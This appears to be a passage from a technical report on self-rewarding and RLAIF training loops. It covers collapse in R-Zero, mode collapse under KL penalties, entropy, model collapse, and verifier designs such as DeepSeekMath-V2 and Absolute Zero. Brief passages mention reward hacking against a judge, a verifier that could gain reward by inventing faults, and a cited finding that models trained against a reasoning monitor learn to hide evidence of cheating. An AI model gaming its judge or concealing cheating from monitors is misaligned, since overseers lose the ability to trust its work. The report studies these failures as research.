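Training the model on its own verdicts halved its accuracy, whereas Yuan and colleagues reported gains. Their judge had first learned from human rankings, and it rated general helpfulness rather than hard mathematics, where a mistake in a polished solution is easy to miss. Voting works better because it rewards a wrong answer only if several solutions reach it.

In Tan and colleagues' remedy (second-to-last row), two versions of the policy write eight answers each and pool their votes. When they agree confidently, the majority answer is rewarded. When they disagree, less common answers also get some credit. The two versions train on different questions so that their mistakes don't become identical, and they are merged into one model at the end. This closed most of the gap with training on correct answers.

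### Fifteen rounds of R-Zero

R-Zero, a 2025 method, removes another outside input by having the model write its own questions. It uses two copies of the model, a questioner and a solver. The questioner gets the highest reward when half of the solver's answers to a question match the solver's most common answer, because such a question should be neither too easy nor too hard. If a share $\hat p$ of the answers matches, the reward is $1-2\,|\hat p-\tfrac12|$, minus a penalty for repetitive questions. The solver then trains on its most common answers.

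*When Updating Stops Being Learning* reports a 15-round run with Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained 4-billion-parameter model. On 500 held-out mathematics problems, accuracy was 41.6% after round 2 and peaked at 43.0% after round 4. It fell to 38.3% by round 8 and 28.9% by round 15. The share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts also fell, from 75.4% at the peak to 55.6%, so the decline was more than a loss of consistency. The paper dates the start of the decline to round 9, but accuracy at round 8 was already 4.7 points below its peak.

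The paper proposes an early warning called learnable information gain. After each round, engineers fit a small language model, the proxy, to all the questions and answers from that round. They then measure how much harder the next round's text is for the proxy to predict. Let $\mathcal D_t$ be the text from round $t$ and $\ell_{t-1}(x)$ the average negative log-probability per token that the proxy from round $t-1$ gives to text $x$. The gain is

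$$C_t=\operatorname*{avg}_{x\in\mathcal D_t}\ell_{t-1}(x)-\operatorname*{avg}_{x\in\mathcal D_{t-1}}\ell_{t-1}(x).$$

If the proxy fitted the earlier text perfectly, and setting aside the division by length, this would equal

$$C_t=\mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,P_{t-1})+H(P_t)-H(P_{t-1}),$$

where $P_t$ is the distribution of text in round $t$. The KL term measures how much the text has changed, and the other two terms measure whether it has become more or less varied.

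In the R-Zero run, $C_t$ reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Four other signals, including reward variance and text diversity, gave no clear warning. The paper followed six methods for 15 rounds, and in all six, $C_t$ fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping each run after two consecutive rounds below that threshold raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a point below the best checkpoints' average.

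This is a good record, but all six runs eventually declined, so the test could not measure how often the alarm would stop a run that would have kept improving. The signal also estimates the end of the gains better than the start of the losses, which came several rounds later in the R-Zero run.

The measure can also miss a loss of variety. Suppose one round's text is spread evenly over four possible passages, and the next round produces only one of them. The KL term is 2 bits, but entropy falls by 2 bits, so $C_t$ is zero. The measure doesn't account for whether new text is correct, either. The near-random text in Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed runs would be hard to predict, so $C_t$ would probably rise as the model failed.

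At least three of the six methods originally used external signals. STaR keeps only solutions that reach the known correct answer, SPIN uses human-written answers as the preferred ones, and AZR checks programs by running them. If the reruns kept those features, self-judgement cannot be the only cause of the decline.

### A guarantee of confidence

By contrast, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove theorems in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that they call the first rigorous guarantees for repeated self-rewarding. In their analysis, the reward is the log-probability that the current model gives to a response, so each round repeats the sharpening described earlier, starting from the previous round's model.

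Let $\kappa_0$ be the starting model's coverage coefficient, which is large if even its most likely response has a low probability. With $n$ samples per round, the main theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the model, after $T$ rounds, still gives its own top response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is

$$\frac{A+B}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt n},\qquad A=\sqrt{1/c},\qquad B=\sqrt{\kappa_0\,q^{\,T-1}},\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{cn}}.$$

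The constants $c$ and $\gamma$ come from the premises, which can be compared with the runs that collapsed:

| Premise | Majority voting and R-Zero |
|---|---|
| The reward is the log-probability of the whole response | Not met, since the reward depends only on the final answer |
| Prompts come from one fixed distribution | Met in majority voting, but R-Zero writes new questions each round |
| The network can represent the ideal update, and training finds the best fit to the data | Unlikely to hold exactly for any large network |
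| The top response always has a probability of at least $c$ | Very small $c$ for long solutions, and smaller still once the text is nearly random |
| The top response leads every other by a log-probability margin of at least $\gamma$ | Doubtful, since a long solution usually has many near-identical wordings |

Even for a good model, $c$ can be too small for the bound to be useful. If a response has 100 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003. With 5,000 samples, $1/\sqrt{nc}$ is then about 2.7, which rules nothing out because a share of prompts can't exceed 1.

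Further rounds can at most halve the bound, because $B$ is never larger than $A$. The minimum $c$ covers every round, including the start, so the starting model gives its top response a probability of at least $c$ on every prompt. Since $\kappa_0$ is the average of 1 divided by that probability, it is at most $1/c$, which keeps $B$ from exceeding $A$. Fu and colleagues emphasise that $B$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and they interpret this as repetition overcoming a poor start, but their definitions give little support to that interpretation. A very poor starting model makes $\kappa_0$ large, but it also makes $c$ small, which makes $A$ large, and $A$ does not shrink with more rounds.

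Like the earlier theorems on sharpening, this theorem would guarantee confidence but not correctness, even if every premise held. The model that answers 1 to everything is completely confident in its final answer, so it would count as a success under a version of the theorem for final answers. The theorem also does not explain why Yuan and colleagues' model improved, because their reward was a written verdict that the model had learned to give from human rankings.

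### Do the gains stop after two or three rounds?

Most of these runs come close to gwern's estimate of two or three useful rounds. In the Meta-Rewarding experiments, training on answers alone added 4.5 points in the third round and 0.6 in the fourth. R-Zero peaked at round 4. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model each round on the answers it had scored highest. Its length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.7% to 9.6% in two rounds, then dropped to 6.6% after four. Zhou's five-round runs on school arithmetic showed no significant gain at any point.

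The exceptions are mostly short runs. Yuan and colleagues' model was still improving after two self-judged rounds, and the Meta-Rewarding model had its best result in its fourth and last round, so neither experiment shows when the gains would have stopped.

The amount of training in a round also varies between studies. Yuan and colleagues used a few thousand preference pairs per round, and the Meta-Rewarding team used 5,000 instructions. Shafayat and colleagues' model updated its labels at every step, so if each update counts as a round, it improved for hundreds of rounds. But each step used only 16 questions, and the model peaked on DAPO after 6,400 to 9,600 questions, roughly half of the dataset. That is about as much data as one or two Meta-Rewarding rounds.

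The strongest evidence against a fixed limit comes from Tan and colleagues' pair of voting models, whose accuracy kept rising as the training set grew from 8,000 to about a million unlabelled samples. The questions came from outside the loop, and each had a single final answer on which the models could vote. Shafayat and colleagues' single model also trained on outside questions but still collapsed, so the second voter, whose mistakes were partly different, probably did much to prevent collapse in Tan and colleagues' pair.

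## Why the outputs become alike

Once a policy's answers are all alike, the judge has nothing to choose between, and the loop stops however good the judge is. gwern predicted that a student trained on a judge's preferences would undergo mode collapse, meaning its outputs would narrow to a few responses or styles.

Mode collapse can occur without reward hacking, in which a model exploits the judge's mistakes. For example, a model might answer every request for a joke with the same good joke. Reward hacking can also occur without mode collapse, as when a model writes a thousand different wrong solutions and the judge accepts them all.

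Token entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token, is also a poor measure of variety. Suppose a model picks one of 1,000 memorised stories at random and copies it, and each story is 500 tokens long. The model's entropy is only 0.02 bits per token. Another model always writes the same 500-token story but chooses at random between two synonyms at 100 points in it. Its entropy is ten times higher, although a reader would call its outputs identical.

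In model collapse, models get worse as each generation trains on text written by earlier ones. They may lose variety, accuracy or both. This is different from mode collapse, despite the similar name.

Some narrowing is useful. If a question has one right answer and the model gives it 60% of the time, training should raise that to 100%. But for a short story or a research idea, many answers are good and users want different ones. Math problems fall in between, because the final answer should be the same every time, but a model that knows several methods can solve more problems.

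### How small differences in reward grow

The KL-penalised objective from the start of the report can cause mode collapse even if training works perfectly. For a single prompt, the best policy maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_y\pi(y)=1.$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero:

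$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the constants cancel:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

The difference in reward is in the exponent, and a small $\beta$ multiplies it. Take three answers with rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2:

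| | First answer (%) | Second answer (%) | Third answer (%) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 30 | 20 | 1.49 |
| $\beta=1$ | 46 | 31 | 23 | 1.52 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 18 | 29 | 53 | 1.45 |
| $\beta=0.02$ | 0.01 | 1 | 99 | 0.08 |

With $\beta=1$ the distribution hardly changes. With $\beta=0.02$ the model almost always gives the third answer, even though the judge is nearly indifferent between that answer and the first. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.2 means that the judge would prefer the third answer to the first only 55% of the time.

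GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that the objective's optimal policy is itself collapsed, so a better training algorithm would only reach collapse more reliably. They give 0.001 as an example of a low $\beta$. At that setting, a reward 0.1 higher than another output's multiplies the odds of producing the higher-scoring output instead of the other by about $10^{43}$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) had already made the point for training without any penalty, where the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward is correct and the model has explored every possibility.

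An answer can have a probability above zero and still almost never appear. A user would have to ask about 9,000 times to see the first answer in the last row of the table once. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly shows that the best policy under a KL penalty gives every answer a probability above zero, provided the reference model does. It concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but this doesn't follow, because those probabilities can be very small.

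Repeated rounds have the same effect as a smaller $\beta$. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference and the judge's scores stay the same, the policy after $T$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{T r(y)/\beta}$. Fifty rounds with $\beta=1$ therefore end at the same 99% as one round with $\beta=0.02$.

### Equally good answers

When two answers have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. Suppose a model gives one correct solution 45% of the time, another 5%, and wrong answers otherwise. With a pass-or-fail reward and a small $\beta$, the wrong answers disappear and the two solutions end up at 90% and 10%. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) takes this as a sign that training can in theory preserve the full diversity of successful answers. GX-Chen and colleagues emphasise instead that the rare solution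 stays rare relative to the common one, and that lowering $\beta$ further does not change this.

Actual training can lose the rare solution because it works from samples. Suppose a model gives each of two equally good answers half the time. It writes eight answers, and training then adjusts the model to match the proportions in that sample. The sample splits evenly only 27% of the time, so the model usually ends the round giving one answer more often than the other, and it draws the next sample at those new rates. An answer missing from a sample never returns. On average, the chance that two outputs differ falls by an eighth each round, from 50% to about 13% after ten rounds. Eventually one of the two answers is lost at random, and the model gives only the other.

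*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) analyzes two common reinforcement learning algorithms, REINFORCE and GRPO, in a simplified setting with a fixed list of possible answers. It proves that if there is no KL penalty and the updates are small enough, the policy ends up giving a single answer with probability 1. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference model counteracts this drift by raising the probability of neglected answers.

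But even with a penalty, a network may be unable to represent the ideal mixture. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a network can easily memorize one valid answer, but can hardly learn to write every valid answer in the original proportions without ever writing an invalid one. Suppose that 70% of the starting model's outputs are valid, and that the best varied policy the network can learn is still wrong 2% of the time. That policy gets an average reward of 0.98 at a KL divergence of about 0.3 nats from the starting model. Repeating one valid answer that the starting model wrote once in a million attempts gets a reward of 1 at a divergence of 13.8 nats. After subtracting the penalty, which is $\beta$ times the divergence, the varied policy scores higher at $\beta=0.01$ (0.977 against 0.862), but the repetitive policy scores higher at $\beta=0.001$ (0.986 against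 0.980). The paper offers this mechanism as a qualitative prediction.

### Preference for familiar answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that preference data, unlike the rewards discussed so far, are biased against unusual answers. They find that human annotators systematically favour familiar text, and they consider this "typicality bias" a basic cause of mode collapse. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more labels does not remove the bias, because a reward model that fits the preferences perfectly will reproduce it.

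A simple way to represent the bias is to add $\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to the true quality $u(y)$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the preference for familiar text. The best policy then becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{u(y)/\beta}.$$

This is the same sharpening, combined with the reward for quality. If the three answers in the table were equally good, setting $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.1$ would square their starting probabilities and rescale them to 66%, 24% and 11%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.02 would make them 95%, 4% and 0.4%.

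RLAIF replaces the annotators with a model, whose preferences may or may not match theirs. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, as writers and judges at each stage of training. The models wrote 1,389 usable short stories on ten prompts. To measure how predictable each story was, the researchers used a base model from the other family to calculate its average surprisal per token, which is lower for more predictable text. Average surprisal was 7 to 9% lower for stories from the trained OLMo-2 models than for those from their base model, and 24 to 25% lower for Zephyr.

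The judges changed much less. Each compared 200 pairs of stories by the other model family, in both orders. When the judges were asked which story was better, training didn't raise any judge's preference for the more predictable story by even one percentage point in the main estimates. The data cover only ten prompts, so they can't rule out an increase of up to 2.7 points on an average pair. Training did make the judges more sensitive to the length and order of the stories. It also made them useless for judging which story was more creative. Asked that question, one Zephyr judge chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time.

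This is some evidence that training does not make a judge's preferences steadily more conventional, but any bias the base model already had would remain. The OLMo-2 base judge leaned towards the predictable story by about 2 points on an average pair, while Zephyr's base judge showed no clear lean. Even a lean of 2.3 points may matter in training. A judge that picks the familiar answer 52.3% of the time gives it a Bradley-Terry lead of 0.09, and with $\beta=0.02$ that lead multiplies the odds of the familiar answer by about 100.

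Researchers disagree about which stage of training most reduces the variety of a model's outputs. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, after which all of a model's answers meant the same thing for 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA. But in Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment, nearly all the drop in surprise came with supervised fine-tuning. Imitation can spread a cliché. The same 2026 paper cites researchers who traced a recurring story pattern, involving a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning can either increase or reduce variety. Depending on the model and the dataset, outputs can be more or less varied than the human text they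 should match, and further fine-tuning on that text brings them closer to it.

### One attempt and many attempts

For problems with checkable answers, researchers measure a model's range with pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving that problem within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

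Training can raise a model's average chance of solving a problem in one attempt but lower its average chance of solving it at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 5% of the time. Its average is 17.5% for one attempt and 99.7% for a hundred. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the average rises to 45% for one attempt but falls to 50% for a hundred.

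Song and colleagues saw this pattern when they repeatedly trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model on answers it had judged correct. With each round, pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$, on school arithmetic and the harder MATH problems. They suggest the model may fail to recognise correct answers when they are rare, and so filter them out.

Outputs also become alike when the reward comes from known answers, so the judge can't be the whole explanation. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter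 base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share solved within 256 attempts kept falling.

A model with hundreds of attempts might reach a correct numerical answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of competition problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six they could assess. The programming results show the same crossover, and a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

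Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training produces no fundamentally new reasoning and that the base model limits what the trained model can do. The evidence that training narrows the outputs is strong, but the evidence for a limit is weaker. To show that the trained model's reasoning was already within the base model's range, they measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, but only for two problems. They left open whether much longer training would change the result, and the models they studied were small even by 2025 standards.

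Reduced randomness did not fully explain the loss of range. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it did slightly better with many attempts but still solved fewer problems than the base model. Policy entropy can also fluctuate without signalling a fall in accuracy, as it did in the 15-round R-Zero run that *When Updating Stops Being Learning* reports.

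### Trading entropy for reward

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a much more regular relationship in ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers and no KL penalty. Averaged over runs of 2,400 updates, 73% of the fall in token entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200. Performance $R$ on new problems followed entropy $\mathcal H$ closely:

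$$R=-a\,e^{\mathcal H}+b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.7$, for example, accuracy would be 16% at an entropy of 1, 37% at 0.5 and 50% at zero. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the curve predicts a maximum accuracy of $b-a$.

Entropy falls because training mostly strengthens answers that were already common. Rewarding a correct answer that has a probability of 60% makes the model more certain, while rewarding one that has a probability of 5% at first makes it less certain, because that answer now competes with the usual one. Cui and colleagues show that the change in entropy depends on the covariance between an action's probability and its advantage (how much better than average it scored). That covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling.

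The ceiling comes more from the training method than from the model. When Cui and colleagues blocked or penalised updates on a small share of tokens with high covariance, entropy stayed higher and the models improved further. verl's *Recipe*, documentation for the software they used, reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

Low entropy may be more harmful in a loop that relies on the model's own confidence. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that a larger fall in entropy goes with worse calibration, which means the model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether it is right. If that confidence is also the reward, the reward would become less reliable as entropy falls.

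### Model collapse and real data

Sampling noise also explains much of model collapse. Suppose that one text in 1,000 uses a certain rare word. If a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 new texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word. If the next model trains only on those texts, the word is lost permanently. Each generation repeats this process with the previous model's texts, and rare content disappears first. According to *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (Chen, 2025), Shumailov and colleagues formalised this decline for language models in 2023.

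Keeping the real data changes the result. Let $p$ be the true share of texts with some feature, and suppose that each generation adds $n$ texts and reproduces the proportions in its training data exactly. If every generation trains only on the newest texts, each one adds a fresh sampling error with a variance of up to about $p(1-p)/n$, and these errors accumulate until the feature either vanishes or takes over. If the real texts stay in the dataset and new ones join them, the batch from generation $t$ makes up only $1/t$ of the total, so it adds only $1/t^2$ as much variance. The total variance is then at most

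$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots\right)\approx1.64\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

The first term is the sampling error in the real data, so all the later generations together add less than two-thirds of that amount. Rare words in the original texts also stay in the dataset. The calculation leaves out consistent errors, such as overusing a phrase, which more synthetic text would not average out.

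Chen, an independent researcher, generalises the idea of keeping real data. In each round, a model generates $m$ samples, mixes them with an outside source of variety called an entropy reservoir, and trains on the mixture. If $\lambda$ is the reservoir's share, the entropy of an exact mixture can't fall below $\lambda$ times the entropy of the reservoir. Imperfect training lowers this minimum. Under Chen's theorem, expected entropy without a reservoir falls to about $\log m$ or lower, because $m$ samples can't have more entropy than that.

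The floor is easy to verify, but the predicted speed of collapse is less certain. Chen's proof assumes that the slope of the entropy function changes at a bounded rate, and sets the bound to 1. For Shannon entropy, that rate is $1/p$, where $p$ is the output's probability, so it grows without limit as outputs become rarer, and the rarest outputs disappear first.

The experiments used distilgpt2, a very small model by current standards. When it trained repeatedly on its own text, the number of distinct phrases fell quickly. When it chose words somewhat randomly, it kept some variety, but its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose steeply. Replacing a tenth of each batch with real text prevented both problems.

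Chen's list of reservoirs includes real data, a teacher model, web search, human feedback and a uniform distribution over all outputs. They all add entropy, but only some add knowledge. The uniform distribution, for example, meets every condition of the theorem but contains no information about the world.

### From imitation to judged preferences

These results only partly apply to RLAIF, because the models in Chen's experiments imitated all of their own output. A judge that rejects bad answers can stop errors from accumulating, and a KL penalty towards a frozen starting model works much like a reservoir. The penalty protects less if each round replaces the starting model with the latest policy.

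Training on a judge's preferences also narrows the outputs in a way that pure imitation does not. Imitation loses variety through chance, which a larger sample reduces. Preference training is meant to shift probability towards the answers the judge prefers, and more samples make that shift more accurate. Cui's and Yue's experiments used pass-or-fail rewards, under which all correct answers tie. A judge's scores rarely tie exactly, so the exponential effect in the table should be stronger in RLAIF, although neither team tested this. Song and colleagues' experiment is the closest to RLAIF because the model judged its own answers, and the range of answers shrank within a few rounds.

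### Remedies

The simplest remedy is a larger KL penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves variety if the starting model is already capable, but somewhat lowers accuracy on the training problems. If the starting model is weak, the penalty limits its improvement. Yue and colleagues tried only one small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. It left accuracy on one attempt about the same but made the result for 128 attempts much worse.

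An entropy bonus rewards the policy for being uncertain. If it replaces the KL penalty and has weight $\tau$, the best policy gives each output $y$ a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)/\tau}$, so probability still grows exponentially with reward. The bonus also rewards nonsense as readily as new ideas. Cui and colleagues found simple versions ineffective. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) uses entropy more selectively. It finds that uncertainty is highest at words such as "because" and "however", where an argument can change direction, and adds a limited bonus that favours such points.

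Other methods change the reward so that rare good answers can compete. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the reward for an outcome by its current probability. The policy should then produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards, which for the three answers in the table means never, a third of the time and two-thirds of the time. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes a correction called MARA, which follows from the ratio formula. Two answers end up equally likely if

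$$r(a)-r(b)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

Of the two correct solutions that started at 45% and 5%, the rarer one needs an extra reward of $\beta\log 9$, or 0.044 with $\beta=0.02$. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality, for language models and for a model that designs molecules. MARA makes this correction only for answers that score well, so with a judge that accepts many wrong answers, it would spread the policy's probability evenly over those wrong answers.

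A novelty reward trains the model to produce outputs unlike its others. R-Zero uses one for its questions. It groups similar questions and subtracts a penalty from each question's reward in proportion to the size of its group. In the 15-round run, this penalty was not enough to keep the loop improving.

None of these methods gives the model new information about the world. Suppose a model doesn't know the gender of a French noun and uses *le* and *la* half the time each. Without them, training might settle on the wrong article by chance. Preserving diversity keeps both in use, so a judge that knows the gender can still correct the model later, but seeing both doesn't help a judge that doesn't know it. Variety can help more on a mathematics problem, because a model that tries an unusual approach may find a proof that a competent judge can check.

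Yue and colleagues' comparison with distillation shows how much a better source of training data can help. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The trained model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

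## Where new information and useful compute could come from

DeepSeek-R1's solutions widened the range of problems the smaller Qwen model could solve because R1 was already much better at mathematics. Developers of the strongest model have no better model to copy, so they need another source of improvement. They can use more computation on an answer than the model normally gets, use checks that return an exact verdict, or bring in information from documents, experiments, users or experts.

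### Search, and training on what it finds

The simplest kind of search is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to each prompt and selects the best one. The policy then trains on the selected answers. This adds computation to the loop but no new facts.

Searching over several attempts can raise accuracy a lot before any training. *FineVerify* (2026) tested this on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that a model answers by looking through documents. Checking 16 attempts in fine detail and choosing among them raised accuracy to 70.0%, from 49.5% with one attempt. Taking the most common answer hardly helped, because many attempts were wrong in plausible ways.

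The judge can even be an older and cheaper model than the policy. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) improved a judge by asking it for finer scores, repeating each evaluation and splitting the criteria into parts. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, which raised the success rate from 81.8% to 86.4%. A round of training could aim for this gain, but the result doesn't show that training would achieve it.

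gwern compared search in language models to a chess program that looks one or two moves ahead. The first moves of lookahead help a great deal and further ones much less, and the program itself stays the same unless someone trains it on the results.

How much a second round can add depends on the problems that remain. Suppose the judge is perfect and the policy gets 16 attempts at each problem:

| Chance of success per attempt (%) | Chance of at least one success in 16 (%) |
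|---|---|
| 20 | 97 |
| 1 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 |

After training, the policy may solve problems it used to solve 20% of the time on its first attempt, so search no longer helps with them. The next round can improve the policy as much as the first did only if practice on those problems also makes harder ones easier, for example by raising a 1% chance of success to 20%. In AlphaZero, a better network took the search to new positions, so search remained useful for a long time. A language model needs a supply of problems just beyond its ability and a judge that can still recognise correct solutions. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the judge's mistakes seem to have stopped the gains well before the problems ran out.

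### Giving the judge better conditions

A judge that is no better a model than the policy can still help it improve if the judge has tools, more time, a reference answer or, as in the debate experiments, a critic that argues against the proposed solution. Any of these can make the judge's verdicts more accurate, and training on the resulting rewards carries that improvement into the policy's weights.

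*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several automated judges with human verdicts on whether AI agents had met 2,464 criteria across 24 investment-banking tasks. The paper's own judge, Gandalf, can inspect the environment in which the agent worked and receives guidance about the field. Using Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf reached an F1 score of 0.864, compared with 0.852 for the strongest alternative, at a fifth of the cost. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses.) With GPT-5.4 models, it improved F1 by more than 0.12. The team did not use the judges' verdicts to train a policy.

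Access to the agent's environment also makes a judge harder to fool. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) notes that models trained against a monitor that reads their reasoning can learn to hide evidence of cheating. The paper's judge, SAURON, therefore checks an agent's claims against the final state of the environment and the record of the agent's actions before taking those claims into account.

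A reference answer helps the judge with one task, so developers need another answer once the policy has learned that task. Extra thinking time can help again in each round, because developers can use the newest model as the judge and let it think for longer than the policy does. But longer thinking soon stops improving the verdict if the judge repeats the same mistake every time.

### A proof verifier that keeps pace

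Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) show in *DeepSeekMath-V2* how developers can renew a judge's advantage. They wanted to train a model to write proofs in ordinary language, which a program cannot check. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs for them. Mathematicians then graded a sample of the proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, and 0 for fundamentally flawed.

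The team trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and grade it. If the verifier gave grade $s'$ and the expert gave $s$, the verifier earned a reward of $1-|s'-s|$. The verifier could therefore earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while inventing the fault. To prevent this, experts also graded the verifier's analyses, and the team used those grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults exist. Including the meta-verifier's score in the reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, although the meta-verifier itself measured that quality.

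The model that writes the proofs also has to assess them. Its reward, apart from a check on format, is

$$0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's grade for the proof, $s'$ is the model's own grade and $m$ is the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment. A worthless proof that the model presents as perfect earns 0. The same proof earns 0.24 if the model lists its faults accurately, and a complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. Admitting a mistake therefore pays better than hiding it, and correcting it pays best.

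As the model improves, its remaining mistakes get harder to spot, so Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof. The meta-verifier then checked every reported fault several times, and most of those checks had to confirm it. If enough confirmed analyses gave the proof the lowest grade it had received, that grade became its label. If no analysis found a genuine fault, they labelled the proof correct. They discarded the unresolved proofs or sent them to experts.

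If the verifier detects a certain kind of fault in only 20% of its readings, sixteen independent readings will catch it at least once 97% of the time. Training on the resulting labels can teach the verifier to detect the fault in a single reading, and the process can then be repeated with the subtler faults of the next policy. In the last two training rounds, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts' grades entirely with these automatic labels, which they report agreed well with expert judgements.

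The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the scores did not come from the model's own verifier. Reaching them took a very large search, which began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, followed by up to 16 rounds of refinement. The results do not show how much the model gained from the automatic labels and how much from the expert grades.

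If the verifier never detects a certain fault, the labelling pipeline will mark the faulty proof as correct, no matter how many times the verifier reads it. The next verifier then learns to accept that fault.

### Absolute Zero

A program's output leaves less room for such mistakes, because a computer can run the program. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a training loop on this idea. One model writes tasks and solves them, and Python, a programming language, supplies the correct results. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out the missing part:

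- In deduction, the model sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce that output.
- In induction, it sees half of a set of inputs and outputs, with a short description, and writes a program that must also work on the other half.

When the model proposes a program and an input, Python runs them and rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results in two runs. The model then tries to solve the remaining tasks. A correct solution earns 1, a wrong one in the right format earns −0.5, and one with a formatting error earns −1.

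The model also gets a reward for proposing useful tasks. If it solves a task in a share $\bar r$ of its attempts, the reward for proposing that task is $1-\bar r$, but tasks it always or never solves get no reward. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a task solved once and 0.5 for one solved four times. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest tasks that the model can sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. R-Zero's reward is highest when the share is one half.

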